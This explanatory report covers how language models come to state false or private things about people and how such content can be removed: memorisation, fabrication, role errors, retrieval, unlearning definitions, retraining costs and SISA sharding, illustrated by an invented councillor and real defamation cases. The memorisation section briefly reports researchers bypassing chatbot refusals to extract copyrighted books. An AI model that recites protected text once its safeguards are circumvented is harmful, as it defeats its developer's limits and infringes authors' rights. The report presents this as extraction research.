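# Removing defamatory or harmful content from a trained AI model

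## What removing content from a trained model can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to ask about other people. Some of the answers are false, and some reveal information that should have stayed private. Someone who finds such an answer about herself may ask the company to remove it. Unlike a credit agency's records, a model contains no file about her that can be corrected, and "removing" the content can mean several different things.

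### Weights and training

A model contains weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the simple processing units that make up the model. A person couldn't read any meaning from a single weight.

Training typically begins with random weights. The software feeds the model a batch of text, has it assign a probability to every candidate for each next word, and measures how little probability went to the words that really followed. It then computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have shrunk that error, and moves the weight one small step in the better direction:

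new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

Training then moves to the next batch. Pre-training, the first stage, runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning follows and uses far less text. The developer continues adjusting the model on chosen examples, or rewards answers that people rate well.

Suppose one of those batches contained a blog post about a local politician. Training on the post slightly changed almost all the weights at once. The company could not undo the post's effect by logging that change and subtracting it later, because the size and direction of every later change depended on the weights at the time. The post therefore slightly altered every later training step, and no portion of the final weights belongs to it alone.

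A single fact can depend on a small group of a model's components rather than equally on all its weights. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched four models for such groups and found a different one for each way of asking about a fact. In one model, with facts about countries' official languages, switching off the group used for one question format cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by 8 per cent or less. They also followed a model through its training. In 47.9 per cent of the cases they could test, a fact that the model already produced in one format did not appear in another when expected.

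Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how models recall facts across their layers, the successive stages of computation. Recalling a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue usually took several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one alternative route through other layers also produced the right answer. Both teams studied well-documented facts. We can only guess how a rumour about an obscure person is stored in the weights, but there is little reason to expect it to be less scattered.

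A clerk can find a row in a database, delete it, and run the query again to confirm that it is gone. Delisting a search result is nearly as simple: the search engine stops showing a link in searches for a certain name, while the page itself stays on the web. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, the Stanford researcher Ken Liu (2024) points out that the European right to have personal data deleted was workable for structured stores like these, but that nobody designed it with machine learning in mind. Training data are still a database of sorts, and a company can delete documents from them. But Gray and Smith (2025) note in *Technologist Roundtable* that this does not change a model that has already been trained.

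### The case of Marta Lind

An invented case makes the options easier to compare. Marta Lind sits on a town council. When a user asks who she is, a chatbot answers that she is a councillor and a convicted fraudster. No court has ever convicted her of anything, and she wants the statement gone. What the company can do about it depends on where the statement came from, so the case has three versions:

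- In the thirty-document version, the falsehood stands in 30 of the documents in the training data: a blogger's accusation, some reposts of it, a few forum threads. The model repeats what they contain, which is a matter of memorisation.
- In the no-document version, nothing in the training data accuses her of anything. The model composes the claim out of patterns in other text, and the usual words for this are fabrication or hallucination.
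- In the web-page version, the chatbot runs a search when the user asks, software copies a page with the accusation into the model's input, and the model summarises it.

The web-page version is possible because a chatbot is more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other software. Retraining the model would not help Lind here. Taking down the page might, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes deleting a source record from deleting the copies of it in an index, a cache or a chatbot's stored memory. A company that does only one of these has not shown that the accusation no longer reaches the model.

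### Four goals under one name

Suppose the company agrees to "remove" the statement. An engineer could take this to mean undoing the effect of the 30 documents, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. She could also remove all the model's knowledge of the topic, either Lind herself or her supposed fraud. She could replace the false fact with the true one, that Lind has no criminal record. Or she could just stop the output, by training the model to decline the question or by putting a filter between the model and the user.

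Undoing the effect of documents is precise, since the target is a list of files, but it leaves open what the model should output afterwards. Removing a topic involves no such list, so someone has to decide what the topic includes. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a request to "forget Stephen King", which could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. A request to forget Marta Lind could similarly cover her voting record, which she presumably wants voters to be able to find. Even a model with no information on Lind will produce some answer when a user asks about her. Liu raises the same problem with Joe Biden, asking who he is if not a politician, and counts a confidently wrong answer among the plausible results. For Lind, such an answer could be worse than the model's original output.

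Replacing a fact, which researchers call model editing, is closest to what she would ask for in her own words. The company has to know the truth, which is easy with a court register but much harder when the facts are in dispute. The model also has to give the new fact however a user words the question. That is difficult because, as the findings of Elhelo and colleagues suggest, an edit aimed at one question format may not change the answers to others. Stopping the output usually takes the fewest resources of the four, but it can leave the accusation in the weights.

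Researchers have used the word "unlearning" for all of these. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for undoing the effect of specified documents. They also object that many tests check only whether the old answer has disappeared. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on such a test, while a model that had never been trained on the documents might score worse because it could still give a partly correct answer.

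### Untraining and unlearning

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction. It defines untraining as reversing the effect of training on a given set of examples, so the ideal result matches a model trained on everything except those examples. It uses unlearning for the broader task of removing a concept or behaviour that the given examples only illustrate, so the ideal result matches a model trained without any instance of it.

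The paper illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning with a drawing of a dataset of shapes. The examples to remove are two circles and a star. Many other circles stay in the data, but few other stars do. After perfect untraining, the model still handles the two circles correctly, because the remaining circles are enough to learn from, but it fails on the star. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it fails on every circle and star.

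The thirty-document version of Lind's case works like the circles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chatbot calls her a fraudster in 60 of 100 conversations, and a model trained from scratch without the 30 documents would do so in 35. The documents then account for 25 of the 60. Perfect untraining would lower the rate to 35. Lowering it to zero would count as a mistake, because untraining is defined as matching the retrained model.

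The other 35 could come from reposts that the company's search missed, or from text that is entirely true. For example, one article might report that the chair of the council's finance committee went to prison for fraud in 2016, and the council's website might list Lind as the chair, a post she took up in 2019. Neither page contains the falsehood, so nobody compiling a list of documents to delete would think to include them.

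If no training document contains the claim about Lind, the existing model already is the model trained without such documents, so untraining has nothing to remove. Unlearning in the larger sense hardly helps either, because the training data contain no instances of the claim to leave out. Widening the target to "accusing local politicians of crimes" would mean leaving out accurate court reporting too. Triantafillou and colleagues say that their definition fits only where a well-defined part of the training data underlies the behaviour, so it does not cover a pure fabrication about Lind.

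*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence that a model can still produce deleted text even after full retraining. The team trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half a model completed word for word when given the first. They found 151,598 such passages for the model with 1.6 billion weights. After they deleted the exact passages from the training data and trained again from scratch, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of them. The strictest filter cut any stretch of text sharing five tokens in a row with a target passage. It removed roughly 31 per cent of the training data, and the new models still completed about 1 per cent of the passages. Whenever the team searched the original data for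 the source of a surviving passage, they found near-duplicates. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

These are small models by 2026 standards. Much of the surviving text was website boilerplate, which exists in many near-copies, though so does a smear that spreads through reposts. The experiment also counted only word-for-word completions, but a claim that Lind is a fraudster is harmful in any wording.

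The two proposals on terminology conflict, because Yoon and colleagues want to use "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Most papers still use "unlearning" loosely to mean changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain material.

### Removing inputs and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, a large team of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguishes removal, which concerns what went into the model, from suppression, which concerns what comes out. It argues that these are different aims and that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

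A filter that blocks every answer putting Lind's name next to the word "fraud" suppresses the claim but doesn't change the model's weights. A roundabout question may still draw the claim out. The filter would not satisfy a law that required deleting the documents' influence.

A model can also produce content that is not in its training data, and the paper gives two examples. A company can delete every document that contains a particular phone number and retrain, and the new model can still output that number because it has trained on many others. The second example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Some of these were people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, so the model can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse although its training set contained no unlicensed Disney images. The paper calls what is explicitly in the training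 data observed information, and what a model can derive from it latent information. Removal works on observed information, but the false link between Lind and the 2016 conviction is latent.

Removal can have an effect even when it guarantees nothing. The paper accepts that it can make an output less likely, and in the retraining experiment a wide enough filter reduced the share that survived from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. If the claim about Lind appeared in two conversations out of 100 instead of 60, she would benefit greatly. But the argument does undermine two inferences that a company or regulator might draw: that the model cannot output the claim because the documents are gone, and that the documents' influence is gone because the output has stopped.

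Users can also bring the content back themselves. If someone pastes the blogger's accusation into the chat and asks for a summary, the model may well give one, whatever the company has done to the weights. In the web-page version of the case, the system adds the text automatically. Of all the measures above, only a filter on the answers can work in all three versions. But Bogen and colleagues observe that a system may have to retain information to block it, so the company would be keeping a record that ties Lind's name to fraud. A crude filter would also block the sentence "Marta Lind has never been convicted of fraud".

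Companies have mostly chosen suppression. At a July 2025 meeting of researchers and data protection regulators, which Gray and Smith summarised for the Future of Privacy Forum, the experts agreed that developers were relying on filters and were not yet routinely retraining models or adjusting weights to remove content. At least one of them objected that users can get around filters, and that what a model stores matters even if it rarely comes out. Bogen and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that in many cases people really care about the output. That seems true of Lind, whose problem is what voters read. A working filter would solve most of that problem for as long as only the company ran the model. It would do much less for someone who objects to a company holding her medical history at all.

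## How a model comes to say something false or private about a person

A chatbot could have memorised the accusation against Marta Lind from its training data, fabricated it, or retrieved it from a web page. A voter reading the answer couldn't tell which, but the company has to find out because each case needs a different remedy.

### Memorisation

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a score for how much a model's output on one example depends on having trained on that example. Triantafillou and colleagues give it as a difference between two probabilities:

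memorisation score = chance of the example's answer after training on all the data − chance of it after training on all the data except that example

For example, a model trained on a photograph of a cat labeled "chair" can learn to output "chair" for it. A model trained on all the data except that photograph will output "cat", so the photograph's score is close to 1. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to 0, since the other cat photographs are enough for the model to learn to output "cat" for it. Examples score high when nothing else in the data would predict them, which is often true of a false accusation of fraud.

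When many documents repeat the same accusation, checking them one at a time can make it look as if none of them mattered. If Lind's company leaves out one of the 30 documents, the model still learns the accusation from the other 29, so each document may score close to 0. But in the invented numbers used earlier, the 30 together raise the rate from 35 conversations in 100 to 60, a score of 0.25 for the group.

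Computing such scores for a chatbot would require training large models repeatedly, so researchers mostly rely on extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. In the usual test, which resembles the one in the retraining experiment, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage, and it must complete the other 50 exactly. A model is unlikely to succeed by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that even a model giving every correct token a 90 per cent probability would complete all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

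The test can still mislead if the prompt contains the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares training passages with similar passages that the model never trained on. When the prompt included the target text, capable models reproduced both kinds at essentially the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. Similarly, if someone asks a chatbot "Is it true that Marta Lind was convicted of fraud?" and it repeats the claim, it may be copying from the question.

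*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists repetition, model size and prompt length among the strongest influences on memorisation. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text, summarises earlier measurements showing that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. In those measurements, deleting repeated passages before training cut word-for-word memorisation roughly tenfold, and near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a blogger's accusation when others repost it, even if every reposter changes a few words.

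*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a similar logarithmic relationship between model size and memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1-billion-weight model reproduced so little text exactly that the researchers had to switch to a looser measure to compare it with a 3-billion-weight model trained the same way.

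A model tends to reproduce more of a text when the prompt includes more of the original or repeats the request. A passage missing from the model's most probable answer may appear when the software samples many answers. Tests that count only exact matches also miss some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits.

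Models memorise only a small share of their training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1 and 10 per cent of training sequences. These figures are averages, and the share varies widely between documents, as studies of whole books show.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from a collection that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of completing it exactly. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. It generated a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel when given the opening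 words. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, similarly rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, and found that extraction rose with a book's popularity.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. They recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, neither of which refused the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the team bypassed the safeguards, Claude produced 95.8 per cent of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4 per cent. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used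 to rank them. Most of the team's experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10 per cent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

These results show that a model's weights can hold long texts, and that its refusal to recite a text is not evidence that the text is absent. They are a poor guide to Lind's chances, because thirty documents are far fewer than the copies and quotations of Harry Potter on the web.

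### Fabrication

A model also outputs false statements that no document contains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

One explanation is statistical. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and 200 of these concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate that about 20 per cent of further statements will concern people whose birthday does not appear in the data at all. The model has no information about those birthdays, and a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that produces birthdays as readily as its training text does will therefore get about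 20 per cent of them wrong. The errors mostly concern people missing from the data, and the people mentioned once are used only to estimate how often missing people will come up.

Kalai and Vempala had proved a first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper extends it to questions and to the answer "I don't know", and derives it from a more general result. Imagine using the model as a lie detector that accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the detector will often fail. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the detector's error rate, minus some correction terms. For facts without a pattern, this gives:

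rate of false answers ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million examples and 20 per cent seen once, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves a lower bound of about 18 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model. With one million examples they subtract more than 12 points, so the bound is close to 20 per cent only when the training set is large.

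Calibration, in this theorem, means that the outputs to which the model gives a high probability make up the same total share of its output as of real text. Pre-training pushes the model towards calibration because it reduces training error, and if those outputs had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce that error. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text contains answers.

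The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, correct answers follow no pattern, each fact is written in only one way, and users ask the kinds of questions found in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the data contain mistakes, facts have several wordings or users ask unfamiliar questions. The theorem also applies only to base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet fine-tuned. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions from the 2023 version: a calibrated model must produce some false statements if enough facts are missing, and the rate of false statements roughly equals the share of facts that are missing.

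Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so reliably because of the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that response, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90 per cent.

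In Lind's case, this accounts well for invented details such as the date of a trial, the name of a judge or the length of a sentence, but it explains little about the accusation itself. "Has she been convicted?" has one wrong answer, so the second term in the bound equals 2, which makes the bound negative, and it rules nothing out. (The paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but that one depends on how well the model can tell true from false.) Most people have no conviction, so a model that followed the odds would answer no unless something linked the crime to her name.

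### Known and unknown names

A model can decline a question about a person it has no information on, and *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified part of the mechanism that controls whether it declines or makes up an answer. The study found internal signals in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish familiar names of athletes, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unfamiliar" signal, the chat version tended to decline the question. When they strengthened the "familiar" signal for a name the model could have no information about, it tended to make up an answer.

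*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but signals for a familiar name switched that default off. The name Michael Jordan activated these signals, and the invented name Michael Batkin did not. When the researchers activated them by hand for Batkin, the model made up an answer about which sport he played.

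The same study offers an explanation for errors that arise without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written. The same could easily happen with a town councillor, because minutes, election results and the local newspaper make her name familiar but contain little information about her. This is a guess about Lind, since the experiments used well-known names and invented ones, with hardly any in between.

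### The reporter and the whistleblower

In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal involving Australia's Reserve Bank. Hood had exposed the scandal as a whistleblower. In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a journalist from the Tübingen area of Germany, as a confessed child abuser, a con man who preyed on widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. Bernklau had covered these crimes as a court reporter. Copilot also gave his home address and phone number.

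Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, class both cases as errors of role, in which the event is real and the person has a real connection with it, but the model changes what the person did. Training could produce this error because a court reporter's name appears beside descriptions of crimes in many articles. A model that learns which words go together will learn to associate "Bernklau" with "abuse" and "fraud", while only a byline may separate him from the defendant. The model may then describe him as the perpetrator, because far more text connects people with crimes they committed than with crimes they reported on. This explanation is likely but not established, since nobody appears to have traced either man's case through the model's weights.

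Other cases in their collection fit the same description. One output described the journalist Celina Euchner as married to a rapper she had interviewed. Another described Clyde Vanel, a New York legislator, as accused of sexual harassment, when he had called for a colleague to resign over such an accusation. Models also merge people who share a name, as when one combined the terms of office of two senators called Grundy who served a century apart. Linking Lind to the 2016 fraud conviction of her predecessor as committee chair would be an error of this kind. By contrast, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whose complaint this report discusses under data protection law, had no connection with the murders that ChatGPT attributed to him.

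Role errors have features of both memorisation and fabrication. The accusation is a fabrication because it appears in no document. But it depends on particular documents, all of them accurate, and a model trained without Bernklau's articles might never have produced it.

### Retrieval

In the web-page version of Lind's case, the model gets the accusation from the search results, so its weights don't need to contain anything about her. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work broadly like this and have already led to a defamation-related ruling in Munich.

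A model that answers from a web page can say something false in two ways. It may faithfully summarise a page that contains a falsehood, which Magnussen and Böhme would not count against the model because its task was to preserve what it received. It may also garble an accurate page, for instance by making the reporter the defendant. Copilot can search the web, so Bernklau's case may have involved his own articles in the input as well as what the model learned in training.

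Retrieval can also harm privacy even when everything on the retrieved pages is true. Someone's employer, street and running club may each be public on a different site. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the risk that a system will gather these details into a profile, which used to require slow work by a person.

### What models associate with ordinary people

In *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), Dimitri Staufer of the Technical University of Berlin tried to measure what models associate with individuals. He took 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, and tested 15 models on each person's occupation, languages, birthplace, gender and citizenship. For each fact, he wrote a sentence in eleven wordings and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the true value than to 100 false ones.

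Raw probabilities would mislead, since a model may favour "English" for anyone called Smith. Staufer therefore scores a value by how much the person's name raises its probability compared with "this person", and subtracts the average rise for similar-looking names. With Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting memorisation rate was 38.8 per cent for the well-known group and 22.4 per cent for the lesser-known. This strict measure rewarded consistency across wordings. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for the well-known group rose above 80 per cent, so a company learns very little from a clean answer to a single test question.

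Adding true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates Staufer measured, although he cites earlier work in which such additions helped extract personal details. Even his lesser-known subjects have Wikidata entries, which most people lack.

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, extended this research to commercial models and ordinary people. They first tested eight models on 100 famous names and 100 invented ones, measuring how far each model's answers converged on one value. Answers converged more for the famous names, but convergence did not guarantee truth. Several models kept giving "ambidextrous" for handedness only because of a built-in bias.

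303 EU residents looked up their own names in GPT-4o and judged 45 per cent of its top answers correct. Accuracy was about 94 per cent for gender, 83 per cent for sexual orientation and over 70 per cent for eye and hair colour. Accuracy was under 7 per cent for occupation and under 5 per cent for date of birth. None of the nine people who checked a medical condition got a correct answer.

The high figures seem to reflect inference more than memorised private data. People often put their occupation online, yet GPT-4o almost always got it wrong, while gender can be inferred from most first names. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3 per cent accuracy, against 28.4 per cent for those who thought it did not. Staufer and Morehouse object that accuracy stayed fairly high for minority traits such as blue eyes, where always guessing the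 most common value would fail. But a Scandinavian name makes blue eyes a better guess. Their tool also gave the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with random pairs of letters, and "bl" greatly narrows the possible eye colours.

A correct guess about someone's sexual orientation can do as much damage as a leaked record. Still, participants considered only 4 per cent of the outputs to be privacy violations, while 72 per cent of participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data about them. There is hardly any evidence on accusations. Three participants looked at what the model produced under "convictions", and one judged it correct.

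### Finding the route

If Lind's complaint reaches an engineer, the easiest check is to repeat the question many times in new conversations, with retrieval and stored memory of earlier chats turned off. If the accusation disappears, it probably came from the search results, and the engineer should read the retrieved pages to see whether the falsehood was on one of them or the model introduced it when summarizing them. If the accusation persists, the model can produce it from its weights alone, even if a web page also contains the same falsehood.

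Next she can ask the model about Lind in many wordings, several times each (the section on testing covers how many). The questions should be open and leave out the word "fraud". She should ask the same questions about invented names and other councillors. If the model also produces accusations against them, the problem lies in how it describes local politicians, not in anything it learned about Lind. If only Lind is accused, a court, date and sum that change from one answer to the next, like Kalai's three birthdays, suggest fabrication. Details that stay fixed suggest a source in the training data, though that source may be accurate, because a role error such as Hood's could be just as stable.

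To tell memorisation, confusion between people and fabrication apart, she has to search the training data for Lind's name near words for crime, including misspellings, translations and near-copies. Thirty posts accusing Lind would suggest memorisation. Accurate reports of the 2016 case, together with the council's website, would suggest that the model confused two people. If she finds nothing, fabrication is likely, though the search may have missed something. Usually only the developer can run this search. A business that builds its chatbot on another company's model may have no access to the training data, and Lind has none.

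Finding a document about a person in the training data does not prove that it caused what the model said about her. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Models in the dark* that a model may not memorise a document it trained on. They also warn that someone querying a model from outside may wrongly conclude that it holds nothing about her. Measuring how much one document influenced a large model is still an unsolved problem. Feldman's comparison would answer the question, but it requires training the model again without the documents.

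### What each route allows

The company has the most options when the model has memorised the content, because the content comes from specific documents. It can delete the 30 documents and retrain, or use them as the forget set for adjusting the existing weights, which takes less computation. However, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that some examples are much harder to unlearn this way than others.

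Deleting training data is the wrong remedy for a role error. Removing the documents behind the accusation against Bernklau would mean removing his life's work. It would be better to correct the model, either by editing its weights or by training it further on text that states plainly who did what. Magnussen and Böhme expect errors of role, relation and identity to be harder to fix than a plainly wrong or outdated fact. Copilot's operator used a filter to block Bernklau's name, which stopped the accusations but also kept people from finding a working journalist through Copilot.

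When a fabrication has no identifiable source, there is no training data to use as a forget set. The company can instead filter the answer, edit the true fact into the model or change the model's general behaviour. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily in fine-tuning, or training the model to decline questions about people who are not famous. Lind might be more willing than her voters to have the model decline questions about her.

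When the falsehood comes from a retrieved page, the company can immediately exclude the page and any stored copies, while Lind asks the site's owner to take it down. If the page was accurate and the model garbled it, removing the page would penalise its owner for the model's error. Instead, the company has to improve how the model summarises, or check the answer against the page before the user sees it.

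## Retraining the model without the data

If Marta Lind's company has traced the accusation to the 30 documents, it can delete them and train a new model on everything else. The company discards the old weights, so nobody has to work out how the documents affected them. This is the simplest form of exact unlearning, and researchers judge faster methods by how closely they match it.

### Retraining as the reference standard

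Two training runs on the same data end with different weights, because training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that different weights therefore don't prove different training data, and that models trained on different data could even end up alike. An inspector could not tell from the weights alone whether the company had left out the 30 documents, so the company has to prove it by showing how it retrained the model.

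Their definition accordingly compares procedures. A method unlearns a document if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the document would. Triantafillou and colleagues give a looser version, from 2021, which permits small differences. Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models:

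Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] + δ

Here A(D without S) is a model retrained on D without S, and U(A(D), S, D) is the model that the unlearning procedure produces from the original model, A(D). No kind of model may be much more likely to result from one procedure than from the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. When both are zero, the probabilities match and the unlearning is exact.

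For example, let R contain every model that calls Lind a fraudster in more than half of conversations, and suppose retraining produces such a model once in 100 runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the quicker method can produce one at most 1.2 times in 100 runs. With ε = 3 and the same δ, the limit is about 20 times in 100, so the guarantee would give her little protection.

Since R can be any set, the guarantee covers every question a user might think of, including ones nobody has tested. This breadth also makes the guarantee hard to obtain, because it requires a mathematical proof about the procedure. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists such guarantees among the field's open problems.

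The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one document can change the result. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a model trained this way already meets the standard for removing a single document, without any further change. For several documents the limits add up, at least in the simplest version of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1 for one document, it is 3 for Lind's 30, which gives the same twentyfold ratio as in the example. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning because any limit above zero leaves the document some influence, and a limit of zero would stop the model from learning.

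### What a training run costs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, a 2025 model. The estimate is based on 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip use at roughly two dollars an hour, and it is very uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

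Training also takes months. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, which the trend reaches in about 2027, because a developer facing a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Lind could therefore wait most of a year for a retrained flagship model. Meanwhile, the company would have to keep the old one running or withdraw it.

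These sums are still much smaller than the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other work that a company would not have to repeat. Their figures imply that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about $32 million and $27 million on a year's final runs.

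A large company could afford to do this once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But no company could do it for every complaint. The cheap alternative is to collect complaints and leave all the documents out of the next model, which the company was going to train anyway. That costs little beyond the search for the documents, but the accusation stays in the current model until its successor is ready. (Whether the law can require more than this is a matter for the section on data protection.)

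### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make retraining cheaper, provided the developer plans for it before the first training run. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the documents at random into shards, say 20, and puts each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The 20 models exchange nothing during training.
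3. Within a shard, it adds the documents in slices, and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before each new slice.
4. When a question comes in, all 20 models answer it, and software takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.
5. When a document has to go, the developer finds its shard, returns to the last checkpoint before the document's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

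The other 19 models never trained on the document, so the removal is exact. To remove a single document, the developer retrains one model on a twentieth of the data, and the checkpoints reduce that retraining by up to a third on average.

Lind's 30 documents spoil this arithmetic. Each has a 95 per cent chance of missing any given shard, so a shard escapes all 30 with a probability of 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. The number of shards affected is on average

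20 × (1 − 0.95^30) = 15.7

The company would have to retrain about 16 of its 20 models, on 78 per cent of the data. The checkpoints also help less, because when a shard contains several of the documents, retraining has to restart from the checkpoint before the earliest one. In the experiments, the time advantage disappeared at about three deleted documents per shard, or about 60 across the company's 20 shards.

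More shards would again reduce the amount of retraining. With 1,000 shards, removing 30 documents would affect about 30 shards, or 3 per cent of the data. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the documents, and models trained on little data are weak. Even on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. With 20 shards, removing eight records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two points. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 39 photographs was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points.

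They also considered putting the documents people are most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. If every page about Lind were in one shard, handling her complaint would take little retraining. But nobody knew in advance that she would complain, and most pages that name her also name other people.

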